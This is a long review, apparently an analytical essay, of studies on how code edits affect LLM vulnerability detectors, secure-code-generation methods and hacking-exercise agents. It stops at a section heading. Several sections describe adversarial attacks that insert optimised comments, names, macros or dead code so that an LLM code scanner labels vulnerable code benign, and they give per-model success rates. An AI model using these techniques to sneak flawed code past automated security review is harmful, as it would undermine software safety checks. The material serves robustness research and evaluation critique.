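Results for LLMxCPG show that changes in both directions at once are easy to overlook. Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues (2025) describe this detector in *LLMxCPG*. It cuts code down to the lines relevant to a possible flaw, then uses a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model to classify them. The researchers edited the code after it was shortened, so their test doesn't cover the shortening step. Their PrimeVul test had only 40 vulnerable and 40 safe functions. The counts below are calculated from the precision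 and recall they report.

| Edit | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Parameters renamed | 19 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Inactive code added | 13 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Code moved into a separate function | 27 | 13 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Moving the code lowered precision from 1.0 to 0.675 and raised recall from 0.45 to 0.675. F1 rose while accuracy fell. The detector found nine more vulnerable functions but also raised 13 false alarms, up from none, which a test on vulnerable functions alone would have missed. Lekssays and colleagues describe lower precision and higher recall as the general effect of edits on PrimeVul, but only this edit had that effect, and the counts are small. Renaming parameters made almost no difference on PrimeVul but lowered recall from 95% to 70% on SVEN, a larger dataset.

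*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on vulnerable files that GPT-4o had rewritten using 19 techniques. A model got credit only if it named the right type of vulnerability. The researchers report that the overall number of detections barely changed, because the rewrites hid some vulnerabilities that the models had found and exposed others that they had missed. Deleting comments, for instance, raised DeepSeek-R1's detection rate on C files from 29% to 35%.

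That finding doesn't hold for virtualization, the most drastic technique, which turns code into instructions for a small custom interpreter. It cut DeepSeek-R1's rate on the same files to 5%. This kind of rewrite is easy to get wrong, so some of the drop may come from files in which GPT-4o accidentally removed the flaw.

Nobody chose these edits, or the seven that Huang and colleagues applied, to defeat a particular model. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) points out that such tests give only a lower bound on the possible harm, because an attacker who gets feedback from the model can cause more.

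### Five edits chosen to mislead

Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, tested targeted edits. In their scenario, a software team uses a language model to scan new code and blocks any code the model flags. The attacker has a vulnerable function that the model flags and wants to get it past the scan with the flaw intact.

The researchers collected 5,000 functions labelled vulnerable, 3,000 from PrimeVul and 1,000 each from BigVul and DiverseVul, with duplicates removed. They edited each function in five ways: renaming a variable, adding a comment, adding an unused macro (a named shorthand that the preprocessor expands), adding a block that the preprocessor removes, and adding a branch that never runs. Each edit included a short text optimised to push a model's answer toward "benign".

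Carried-over attacks used text optimised on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, unchanged, against the other models. Tuned attacks used text optimised on the target model itself, which requires access to the model's internal values. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini were tested only with carried-over attacks because their internal values are private.

Each of the five edits passed the parser check in at least 98% of cases. Sun and colleagues also ran a compiler's syntax check on 1,434 functions that could be compiled on their own. Renaming broke 131 of these (9.1%), and the other four edits broke none. They didn't run the edited programs, but this matters little for comments and removed blocks, which the compiler never processes.

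Three measures describe the results. Let N be the number of vulnerable functions, D the set that the model detects before any edit, and Fₖ the functions in D that it calls benign after edit k. Then

conditional attack success rate of edit k = |Fₖ| / |D|

complete resistance = 1 − |F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ F₃ ∪ F₄ ∪ F₅| / |D|

recall drop = |F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ F₃ ∪ F₄ ∪ F₅| / N

The union contains every function that the model misses after at least one edit. The first two measures exclude functions that the model missed before any edit, because there was no correct answer to change. Multiplying clean recall by complete resistance gives the share of vulnerable functions that the model detects before the edits and after each of the five.

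CodeAstra, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in finding vulnerabilities, detects 3,454 of the 5,000 functions (69.08%). It still detects only 4 of these under each of the five tuned edits. Its complete resistance is therefore 0.12%, and its recall drops by 69 points to 0.08%. GPT-5-mini detects 3,681 functions (73.62%) and still detects 55.96% of those under every edit, which is about 2,060 functions, or 41% of all 5,000.

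The table gives the results for all six models in percent. The last column uses the tuned attacks where there were any. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

| Model | Clean recall | Complete resistance, carried-over edits | Complete resistance, tuned edits | Recall left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.04 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| CodeAstra | 69.08 | 5.00 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
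| StarCoder2-15B | 99.04 | 12.28 | 9.61 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.42 | 0.62 | not run | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 46.00 | 13.00 | not run | 6.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.62 | 55.96 | not run | 41.2 |

The next table shows the conditional attack success rate of each carried-over edit, in percent.

| Model | Renamed variable | Comment | Removed block | Unused macro | Branch that never runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
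| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 65 | 99 | 96 | 60 |
| CodeAstra | 5 | 79 | 43 | 75 | 72 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 87 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 27 | 92 | 99 | 86 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 65 | 72 | 42 | 19 |
| GPT-5-mini | 11 | 18 | 28 | 22 | 18 |

Four of the edits almost never succeed against StarCoder2. The average success rate against it is only 19%, but an attacker would use the macro, which works more often. Against GPT-5-mini, no single edit succeeds more than 28% of the time, but different edits work on different functions, and at least one succeeds in 44% of cases.

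### Random text and optimised text

To test whether any unusual edit would change a model's answer, Sun and colleagues filled the comment with random text of the same length as the optimised text. The random text changed the answer in 13.2% of cases, compared with 91.5% for the optimised text, so most of the effect came from the choice of text.

The evidence is weaker for the other edits. Random renaming succeeded in 7% to 30% of cases, depending on the model. Names carried over from another model succeeded in 5% of cases for CodeAstra and 1% for StarCoder2, both below the lowest rate for random names, so optimising them apparently did not help with these two models. The researchers report no random control for the macro, the removed block or the branch that never runs. StarCoder2's poor result comes almost entirely from the macro, and without a control it is unclear whether the optimised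 text caused it or any similar macro would have done the same.

Misleading comments written by people seem to affect models much less than optimised comments do. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (2026) tested comments such as a false claim that a security team had already checked the code. Over 9,366 trials with eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the effects were small and not statistically significant. Several of these models are newer than those Sun and colleagues tested, so the difference in results may not be due to the attacks alone. Still, someone who ran only this test could easily conclude that comments are harmless.

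### Why a weak attack makes a model look robust

An attack can prove that some edit fools a detector, but it can't prove that none does, because a better edit might work where one failed. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the success rate of renaming alone varied widely depending on which model the researchers used to optimise the new names, as the table shows.

| Model used to optimise the names | Functions that changed to "benign", out of 1,121 | Success rate |
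|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 77 | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 72 | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 302 | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the target itself | 1,038 | 92.6% |

A tester who used only the smallest model would report that the detector withstands renaming in 93% of cases. When the names are tuned to the target, the same detector withstands the same kind of edit in 7% of cases.

Tuning doesn't always strengthen an attack. For CodeAstra, it raised the success rate of renaming from 5% to 85% but lowered that of the removed block from 43% to 17%. For Llama, it lowered the success rate of comments from 65% to 42%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the optimisation got stuck on poor solutions in such cases. An attacker with access to the model could try both tuned and untuned text and keep whichever worked, so for a worst-case estimate, a function should count as resistant only if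 it withstands both.

GPT-5-mini's result is the least certain because the model was tested only with text optimised on another model. Sun and colleagues also tried names optimised on the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but the attack's success rate rose only from 10.6% to 13.4%. They take this as a sign that GPT-5-mini's resistance is real. This is some evidence, but the test covered only one kind of edit, and both models used to optimise the text came from the same family. Text optimised on GPT-5-mini itself might still succeed far more often, as text optimised on Qwen did against Qwen.

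Complete resistance, like measured robust accuracy, is an upper bound, because adding attacks can only lower it. Sun and colleagues instead call it a lower bound on the "security floor". The five attacks also leave out effective variations of their edits. For example, moving the comment raised its success rate against Llama from 42% to 75%.

Most of the figures come from a single optimisation run. When the researchers repeated tuned renaming with three different sets of example functions, the success rate had a standard deviation of 7 to 11 points. Differences of that size between models or edits deserve little weight, but the near-total failures are much larger than this variation.

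### What vulnerable code alone cannot show

All 5,000 functions are labeled "vulnerable", so a detector that flagged everything would seem perfectly robust. Sun and colleagues therefore also ran five of the models on 500 benign functions. The table shows the results of both tests, in percent, before any edits to the code. Balanced accuracy is calculated from the other two columns and is approximate because the vulnerable and benign functions come from separate sets.

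| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.0 | 16.8 | 57 |
| CodeAstra | 69.1 | 70.0 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4 | 11.0 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 36.2 | 55 |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6 | 54.4 | 60 |

CodeAstra flags benign functions as often as vulnerable ones, so its original 3,454 detections were no better than chance. The drop to 4 after the edits therefore shows that it mostly stopped flagging code, not that it lost an ability to find flaws. GPT-5-mini distinguishes vulnerable from benign functions somewhat better, but it still flags more than half of the benign ones. This tendency to flag code may partly explain its resistance to the edits, but can't fully explain it, because CodeAstra flags benign code even more often and has almost no resistance. StarCoder2 is missing from this check, but its 99% recall suggests that it may flag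 nearly everything.

Sun and colleagues also applied their edits to the benign functions. Every one that a model had called benign was still called benign afterward, which they describe as 100% invariance and take as evidence that the edits specifically hide vulnerabilities. But the edits push answers toward "benign", so these answers were unlikely to change anyway. The paper doesn't report how the edits affected benign functions that a model had wrongly flagged, such as CodeAstra's 350, which would be more informative. If the edits also changed those answers to "benign", the models would be responding to the added text regardless of the code around it.

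Wrong labels in BigVul and DiverseVul add some uncertainty, because some functions labeled vulnerable never had a flaw, and changing the prediction to "benign" is correct for those functions. The edits therefore hid fewer real vulnerabilities than the tables suggest. These changed predictions are still failures of invariance, because the edits didn't change whether the functions were vulnerable.

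Sun and colleagues conclude that high clean recall does not guarantee security, and their evidence supports this for the models they tested. Text with no effect on the program changed most answers from five of the six models. A separate comparison in *SoK* (2025) also found little correlation between detectors' clean accuracy and their robustness.

The results don't show that the edited code would reach users, because the study leaves out human reviewers and conventional analysis tools. The optimised text often looks unnatural, especially as a variable name, so a reviewer or an automatic style check might notice it. A tool that analyses the compiled program would not process the comments or removed blocks.

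### Attempts to make detectors more stable

Deleting comments and preprocessor lines before the model reads the code makes three of the five edits useless, but does not affect the other two, renaming and adding branches that never run. It also changes the model's answers on unedited code. Llama detected 133 more vulnerable functions after the deletion, and its false positive rate rose from 16.8% to 18.0%.

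Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on edited examples and then optimised new attacks against the fine-tuned model. The success rate of attacks using comments fell from 42% to 0.2%, and that of attacks using removed blocks fell from 99% to zero, but the success rate of renaming rose from 43% to 90%. Complete resistance increased only from 0.13% to 3.88%, while recall on clean code fell from 31% to 25%. The defence could have looked much better than it was if the researchers had reused the old attacks or tested only comments and removed blocks.

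### Current models working as agents

Newer models often work as agents, which search through a whole program over many steps instead of judging one function. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested nine combinations of models and agent software in October 2026, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5.2. The agent had to produce an input that crashed the vulnerable version of a program but not the fixed one, so it could get no credit for calling everything vulnerable.

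The idea of testing detectors after harmless code changes came from ordinary software updates. Two successive versions of Mongoose, a networking library, behave identically and contain the same vulnerability. An agent found it in the first version but not in the second, where the developers had separated two related function calls.

Zhu and colleagues collected 21 kinds of edit that programmers commonly make, such as moving repeated code into a shared function, and had another model apply them without giving it the vulnerability's location. They compared these with six standard edits, including renaming and removing comments. To check that the edits were harmless, they rebuilt each program, ran its own tests, compared its outputs with the original's on inputs collected over 48 hours of automated testing, and confirmed that the known crash still occurred. They also reviewed 63 edited programs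 manually and judged 58 equivalent to the original. The other five differed only in how they handled null pointers.

The average success rate fell from 32.8% on the original programs to 26.9% after the standard edits and 19.1% after the edits modelled on real development. The edits modelled on real development lowered Claude Mythos 5.2's rate from 48% to about 22% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 63% to 37%. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol four times the budget on six of the more damaging edits raised its rate to only about 42%. Some edits helped, as one would expect, since they were not designed to mislead a model. For example, adding locks around shared data raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 17% to 27%.

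Zhu and colleagues used few programs in the main test, apparently about ten, and chose ones that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve in their original form. This favours the originals, because the model didn't also have to solve the edited versions for a program to be included. When they repeated the test on eight randomly chosen programs, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell by a similar amount, from 67% to 37%. This largely resolves the concern about selection for that model, but eight programs are still a small sample. The significance tests treat the nine combinations of model and software as the sample, so the low p-values provide little evidence about whether the result would hold for other programs.

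The instructions also forbade the agents to build or run the program, so they could only read the code. An agent that could run the program could test a suspected crash and try again, and the same edits might reduce its performance much less.

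## Secure code generation judged by one common test

Models also write new code, and researchers have developed several methods to make that code safer. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (January 2026) tested three of these methods, SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, with one common test in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* They reported that only 7% to 16% of the resulting code was both secure and working, although two of the methods had originally scored above 90% for security. Most of the difference comes from how the common test is scored.

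### Three methods, each with its own test

SVEN (He and Vechev, 2023, *Large Language Models for Code*) makes a model more likely to write secure code by loading a learned sequence of numbers before the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. SVEN learns these numbers from the versions of about 800 programs before and after a security fix.

SafeCoder further trains a model on matched pairs of secure and insecure programs, making the secure versions more likely and the insecure ones less likely. In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) mixed these pairs with ordinary instruction examples to preserve the model's other skills.

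*PromSec* (Nazzal, Khalil and colleagues, 2024) changes only the prompt. When a scanner finds a weakness in the model's code, a separate network repairs the code, and the model writes a new prompt based on the repaired version. The process repeats until the scanner finds no weaknesses or 20 rounds have passed.

The table shows how the developers of each method scored it.

| Method | Security test | Security judge | Test of whether code works |
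|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 18 coding scenarios | CodeQL | HumanEval |
| SafeCoder | 60 coding scenarios | CodeQL | HumanEval and MBPP |
| PromSec | Python and Java programs | Bandit and SpotBugs | Similarity to the original program, plus 20 programs run on random inputs |

CodeQL, Bandit and SpotBugs are static analysers, which search code for known insecure patterns without running it. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short programming problems that rarely involve security. SVEN raised the share of secure code from 59.1% to 92.3% for CodeGen-2.7B, and SafeCoder reached 91.2% with CodeLlama-7B. The security scores and the HumanEval scores came from different programs, so they don't measure how often the same program was both secure and working.

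Another problem with PromSec's Python test is that it uses Bandit both to guide the method and to score the result. The method keeps changing the prompt until Bandit finds no weakness, so a good score is almost guaranteed.

### The common test

In *Toward Secure Code Generation*, Tessa and colleagues used CodeSecEval, a dataset by Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024). The version in the audit has 180 Python tasks covering 44 types of weakness, and a later one has 255 tasks covering 77 types. Each task has an insecure solution, a secure solution, and tests that check whether the code works and whether it resists misuse.

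SVEN and SafeCoder were scored on only the 67 code-completion tasks, with ten attempts at each. PromSec starts from existing code and gave one answer per prompt, so comparing it with the other two is less reliable.

CodeQL, Bandit, the language model GPT-4o, and the tests each checked every output. Under the stated rule, an output counted as secure and working only if it passed all four checks. The table gives the results as percentages of all expected outputs, including those that a method failed to produce.

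| | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure according to CodeQL | 66.3 | 64.8 | 98.5 |
| Secure according to Bandit | 61.2 | 54.6 | 80.7 |
| Secure according to GPT-4o | 7.0 | 10.1 | 20.6 |
| Passed the tests | 5.8 | 3.0 | 13.3 |
| Did not run correctly | 46.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |
| No output | 20.6 | 26.6 | 0 |
| Reported as secure and working | 7.0 | 10.2 | 15.5 |

Tessa and colleagues highlight drops from 66.3% to 7.0% for SVEN and from 54.6% to 10.2% for SafeCoder. They attribute the 54.6% to CodeQL, but it comes from Bandit.

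The last row can't be the result of the stated rule. If an output must pass all four judges, the share that passes can't exceed the share that passes the strictest judge. Only 3.0% of SafeCoder's outputs passed the tests, so the reported 10.2% can't have passed all four. The reported figures would make sense if outputs had to pass only CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o, and not the tests. Under the stated rule, the scores would be at most 5.8% for SVEN, 3.0% for SafeCoder and 13.3% for PromSec.

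### How broken code counts as secure

Static analysers can pass code that doesn't work. In one of the audit's examples, PromSec had to write a function that reads data from a web request. Its code treated the request as the wrong type of object and crashed when the tests ran it. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all classified the code as secure because it contained no recognisable vulnerability.

Tessa and colleagues state that 37% to 60% of the "secure" outputs don't work. These figures are shares of all expected outputs, but the basic point holds, because the table gives enough data to calculate a minimum for the outputs that CodeQL called secure. For PromSec, 60.0% of outputs didn't run correctly and CodeQL flagged only 1.5%, so at least 58.5% were broken and still passed CodeQL. That is at least 59% of the PromSec outputs that CodeQL called secure. The same calculation gives at least 50% for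 SVEN and 44% for SafeCoder.

Some of these failures may come from faulty tests. One task is to decode a login token and load it with pickle, a Python tool for storing objects. The test supplies a token in JSON instead, so a program that follows the instructions fails. The test also requires the function to return a sentence saying an exception was raised, so a program that raises the exception instead fails too. Nobody has reported how many of the 180 tasks have such faults.

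The audit also states that static analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. This figure is the ratio of the share of code that CodeQL marks as secure to the share that passes the tests. Code without vulnerabilities still fails the tests if it returns the wrong answer, so the ratio doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities CodeQL missed.

### Judges that disagree

A manual check in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) gives a better idea of how many flaws the tools miss. Dai, Xu and Tao examined a sample of programs that Mistral-7B had written with SVEN and compared their verdicts with those of five automatic judges. The table covers the 42 programs in their published counts, half of them insecure, and the balanced accuracy is calculated from those counts.

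| Judge | Insecure programs flagged, out of 21 | Secure programs flagged, out of 21 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 | 55% |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 | 52% |
| Bearer, another static analyser | 9 | 6 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 | 55% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21 | 21 | 50% |

The static analysers missed most of the flaws, while the two language models flagged nearly everything. None of the five tools was much better than chance on this small sample. GPT-4o may have been similarly strict in the audit, where it rejected about nine in ten of SVEN's outputs. Tessa and colleagues checked some of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand but don't report how often they were right.

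Requiring every judge to agree catches more flaws, but it also automatically lowers the score. If four judges each wrongly rejected 10% of good programs, and their errors were independent, only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the good programs would pass all four. If Llama-3.3-70B had been one of the judges in the manual check, the score would have been zero regardless of the code.

### Altered prompts

Tessa and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the prompt. They used GPT-4o to reword requests as informal questions and to add misleading comments, such as advice to skip a security check. For SVEN and SafeCoder, they also removed most of the comments. For PromSec, they added unused code.

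They first ran these tests with each method's original data and security judge. Misleading comments lowered the security rates of SVEN and SafeCoder the most, from 93.7% to about 81% for SVEN and from 89.0% to 80.6% for SafeCoder. Informal wording lowered SVEN's rate by about 9 points and SafeCoder's by 3. Reducing the comments to a single short question lowered each rate by about 2 or 3 points.

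Every change raised PromSec's rate from 88% to between 90% and 98%. Tessa and colleagues suggest that harder inputs lead to more rounds of repair, but they also suspect that PromSec produces code that satisfies Bandit without being secure. Adding unused code raised the rate by 3 to 10 points, which contradicts their conclusion that unused code significantly degrades security.

They then repeated two of the changes on the common test. The table gives the reported score and the share of outputs that passed the tests, in percent.

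| | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as secure and working, original prompts | 7.0 | 10.2 | 15.5 |
| With misleading comments | 9.3 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| With informal wording | 3.4 | 4.3 | 15.2 |
| Passed the tests, original prompts | 5.8 | 3.0 | 13.3 |
| With misleading comments | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| With informal wording | 2.1 | 1.3 | 4.8 |

The audit's summary states that the share of code that is both secure and working collapses to between 3% and 17% under attack. That range comes from the reported scores in the table, which were already between 7.0% and 15.5% before the attack. Two of the six scores rose under attack. The tests give a lower range, 1.3% to 4.8%, and show a large fall for PromSec that does not appear in the reported scores.

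With informal wording, SVEN produced an output in 55.5% of cases, down from 79.4%, and SafeCoder in 45.7%, down from 73.4%. These missing outputs account for more than half of the drop in both methods' reported scores.

The changes also seem to have altered the task. For the informal wording, GPT-4o was instructed to write a request that would lead a model to produce vulnerable code. In the pickle example, the reworded prompt asks for the token to be loaded with pickle, which is the operation that makes the code unsafe. The version with misleading comments no longer mentions decoding the token, so a model could fail the test because it wasn't told what to write.

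These tests are still useful for checking whether a method protects a developer who asks for something unsafe, but they don't show that casual wording alone makes code less secure. He and Vechev's test used milder changes to a single database task, and SVEN's code stayed 100% secure.

### Three causes of the lower scores

The dataset, the scoring rule and the prompts all changed between the original studies and the attacks on the common test. In each row of the next table, mainly one of these changes. The figures are percentages, and the maximums in the last row are the shares of outputs that passed the tests.

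| What changed | What stayed the same | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, with misleading comments | Original data and judge | 93.7 to 81 | 89.0 to 80.6 | 88 to 95 |
| Dataset | Original judge, ordinary prompts | 93.7 to 66.3 | 89.0 to 64.8 | 88 to 80.7 |
| Scoring rule | Common test, ordinary prompts | 66.3 to at most 5.8 | 64.8 to at most 3.0 | 80.7 to at most 13.3 |

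The scoring rule had by far the largest effect. The drops that Tessa and colleagues highlight, to 7.0% for SVEN and 10.2% for SafeCoder, also belong in the last row. Both drops come from scoring the same outputs in two ways, so neither is evidence that the methods fail on new data or under attack.

The dataset row also reflects a change in how missing outputs are counted. He and Vechev, like He and colleagues, excluded code that couldn't be parsed or compiled, while the audit counts every missing output as a failure. When missing outputs are excluded from the common test, CodeQL passes 88% of SafeCoder's outputs, almost the same as on SafeCoder's original data. It passes about 84% of SVEN's, still 10 points lower than before. The audit doesn't specify which size of CodeGen it used with SVEN on the common test, so some of that difference may come from the model.

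SafeCoder's steady rate doesn't prove that it works on new types of weakness. In the original study, He et al. tested it on types missing from its training data, keeping the model and the judge the same. SafeCoder made almost no difference there: CodeLlama's code was secure 50.4% of the time with it and 49.3% without it. In each test scenario, CodeQL searched for one particular weakness. If the audit used CodeQL's general rules on the common test, it may have missed flaws that a targeted search would have found.

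### Whether the methods made the code worse

Tessa and colleagues conclude that the security methods damage working code, but their common test can't establish this because they didn't run the original models without the methods. CodeGen-2.7B solves only 14.0% of HumanEval problems on its first attempt without SVEN and 11.7% with it, so it would probably have failed most of the CodeSecEval tasks even without SVEN.

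Dai and colleagues made the missing comparison on other data. They tested the same three methods and a fourth on two sets of more than 1,100 Python tasks each, and ran every model with and without the methods. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, PromSec's original model, on the BigCodeBench set. The last row is calculated from the two above it.

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo alone | With PromSec |
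|---|---|---|
| No warning from Bandit | 75.4% | 84.7% |
| Passed all tests | 50.8% | 31.7% |
| Passed all tests, with no warning from CodeQL, Bandit or Bearer | 32.2% | 24.5% |
| Working programs without a warning | 63% | 77% |

Both columns use the same dataset, judges and tasks, so the difference comes from PromSec. It reduced the number of warnings but broke so many programs that less of the code was both secure and working. GPT-4o's combined score fell much less, from 37.7% to 35.6%. SVEN and SafeCoder also lowered the combined scores of the open models on BigCodeBench.

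Dai and colleagues then looked at cases where a method had turned DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's working but insecure code into code that raised no warnings but no longer worked. There were 69 such cases for SVEN, 63 for PromSec and 20 for SafeCoder. The methods had simply removed the vulnerable part in 75%, 92% and 60% of these cases, respectively.

More recent studies often use the combined score as their main result. *SEEK* (2026) also reports the share of working code that is secure, but that figure can rise when a method breaks programs, as the last row of the table shows. *SoK: AI Secure Code Generation* (2026) found that the method with the best score of this kind often broke working code.

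The combined score has a drawback too, because a program that passes nine of ten tests counts the same as an empty one. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) therefore adds a second score, adapted from Dai and colleagues, that gives partial credit. In the original version, code with a warning gets zero, and code without one gets (eᵖ − 1)/(e − 1), where p is the share of tests it passes. Warning-free code that passes half of its tests gets 0.38. On BigCodeBench, PromSec lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on this second score from 0.44 to 0.38, so the loss isn't just a result of the combined score's all-or-nothing rule.

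Newer models have since replaced all of these, and they write working code far more often. A security method therefore has more working code to protect, but it can also break more of it. This makes the audit's low scores a poor guide to how secure a current model's code is, with or without one of these methods.

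## Hacking exercises rewritten into families of variants

Most of the vulnerability detectors described so far had to judge code by reading it. An agent can also run the code, search it and change it, which gives it other ways to cope with an edit. Take these two invented Python functions:

```python
# Original
def shift(text, step):
    out = ""
    for ch in text:
        out += chr(ord(ch) + step)
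    return out

# Renamed, with a loop and a condition that never run
def queue_map(header, cat_ref):
    while len("abc") > 5:
        for item in range(9):
            cat_ref = item * 3
    remote = ""
    for allow in header:
        remote += chr(ord(allow) + cat_ref)
    if ord("A") == 66:
        remote = remote[::-1]
    return remote
```

Both functions replace each letter with a later one, so a step of 1 turns "hello" into "ifmmp". A reader has to notice that "abc" is not longer than five characters and that the code for "A" is 65, not 66. An agent can skip this by running the second function on a few words, or by deleting the two inserted blocks and checking that the output stays the same. Either check takes extra steps, so an agent's robustness depends partly on how many steps it is allowed.

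*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Gorzynski and colleagues, February 2026) tested agents on rewritten capture-the-flag hacking exercises. The researchers are mainly from Imperial College London and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Their tool, Evolve-CTF, turns an exercise into a family of variants that share one solution. Single edits lowered the agents' success rate only a little, but combining them cut it by about a third. Agents solved few exercises that had been run through an obfuscator, a program that makes code hard to read.

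### One exercise in 24 versions

The 16 exercises are all in Python. Fourteen come from a public collection called InterCode and two from another, Cybench. In three, the agent only has to run a script. In ten, it has to change a program, for example by removing a command that makes it quit too early, or work out what the program checks for. In the other three, it has to write code that decrypts a message.

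Evolve-CTF can rename every variable, function and class, using random programming words or random text in several languages. It can also insert one of four things: loops that never run, conditions that are never true (or error-handling blocks that change nothing), unused functions, or comments. The comments include nonsense text, fragments of other programming languages and misleading remarks about hacking. A fifth option inserts all four, using fewer of each to keep the file about the same size, but later insertions can land inside earlier ones. A separate tool, PyObfuscator, can rename everything, encrypt the text strings and compress the whole program.

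The family has 24 versions, including the original, because the code can be renamed or not, have one of the five insertions or none, and be obfuscated or not (2 × 6 × 2). They form a tree in which each version adds one edit to its parent, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that edit. For example, comparing renamed code with and without inserted loops shows the effect of loops on renamed code. The family has only one random example of each variant, so some differences may depend on where the insertions landed.

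Evolve-CTF runs the exercise's known solution on every variant to confirm that the solution still works. This check is necessary because even code that never runs can change a program's behaviour, as *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* points out. In Python, for example, an assignment that never runs can still turn a global name into a local one and cause an error. The check does not show whether a variant is as hard as the original exercise.

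Honarvar and colleagues tested nine models, four of them at two reasoning settings, for 13 configurations. Each configuration tried each variant five times, which gives 24,960 runs. The agents could use a command line and run Python. They had three guesses at the flag and a limit of 200,000 tokens per run. The InterCode exercises also had a limit of 50 messages.

### Success by edit

The table covers the whole tree. Each figure is the percentage of 1,040 runs in which the agent found the flag, with the 90% confidence interval in brackets.

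| Inserted code | Original names | Renamed | Obfuscated | Renamed and obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 (96.7–99.3) | 97.3 (95.8–98.9) | 28.4 (22.8–33.9) | 27.1 (21.7–32.6) |
| Comments | 97.0 (95.1–98.9) | 96.1 (94.1–98.1) | 28.8 (23.3–34.4) | 27.4 (21.9–32.9) |
| Conditions | 95.1 (93.0–97.2) | 91.0 (88.0–93.9) | 22.9 (17.5–28.3) | 24.5 (19.0–30.0) |
| Unused functions | 94.3 (91.9–96.8) | 89.4 (86.2–92.7) | 24.4 (18.9–29.9) | 23.6 (18.1–29.0) |
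| Loops | 88.5 (85.4–91.5) | 81.2 (76.9–85.4) | 24.6 (19.2–30.1) | 25.1 (19.5–30.6) |
| All four | 64.0 (58.9–69.2) | 55.7 (50.3–61.1) | 24.7 (19.3–30.2) | 24.2 (18.7–29.8) |

Renaming alone lowered the agents' success rate by less than one point. In Sun and colleagues' test, even random new names harmed the detectors more than this. The agents could run the code, which probably explains part of the difference, but they had other advantages. They were mostly newer models working on easy exercises. A flag also has a recognisable format, so an agent can usually tell when it has succeeded, whereas a detector gets no such sign.

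Honarvar and colleagues' conclusion that models are robust to renaming holds only when renaming is the sole edit. When other code was also inserted, renaming went with a larger loss, 7 points in the versions with loops and 8 points in those with all four insertions. Meaningful names may help an agent distinguish the original code from the insertions. However, the renamed and unrenamed versions come from separate branches of the tree, so their random insertions may also differ.

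Loops raised the failure rate from 2% to 11.5%, and to 19% in renamed code, a larger effect than the researchers' summary of "highly robust" suggests.

The four kinds of insertion lowered the success rate more together than their separate effects would predict. Separately, they lowered it by 1.0, 2.9, 3.7 and 9.5 points, or 17.1 in total. The combined version lowered it by 34 points, despite having fewer insertions of each kind.

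After obfuscation, further edits made little difference. PyObfuscator already renames everything, and compression hides any inserted code until the agent unpacks the file.

### Searching and unpacking

Over all 13 configurations, agents used 4,440 commands on the original exercises, 4,535 on the renamed ones and 8,776 on those with all four insertions. Most of the increase came from tools for searching files and printing selected lines. Agents used `grep`, which searches for text, 1,786 times on the versions with all four insertions and fewer than 30 times on the originals.

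One exercise, Primary Knowledge, uses a faulty form of RSA encryption. RSA relies on a large product of two primes, but this program uses a single prime, which makes the message easy to decrypt. When DeepSeek V3.2 opened the renamed version with all four insertions, the file was too long to display. The model searched for words such as "encrypt" and "flag", found the line that loads the flag, and then searched for functions that convert text to numbers. After printing a few lines around each match, it had enough to break the encryption.

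When the code was obfuscated, successful agents usually recognised the compressed data and wrote a short script to unpack it. In one run on Primary Knowledge, DeepSeek V3.2 did this at once and solved the exercise. In another, it made a typing error in the script, gave up on unpacking, and tried to run the program instead. That failed because a software package was missing, and the agent used many tokens trying to install it. It eventually unpacked the code, but reached the token limit while studying the encryption.

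### Whether the token limit caused the failures

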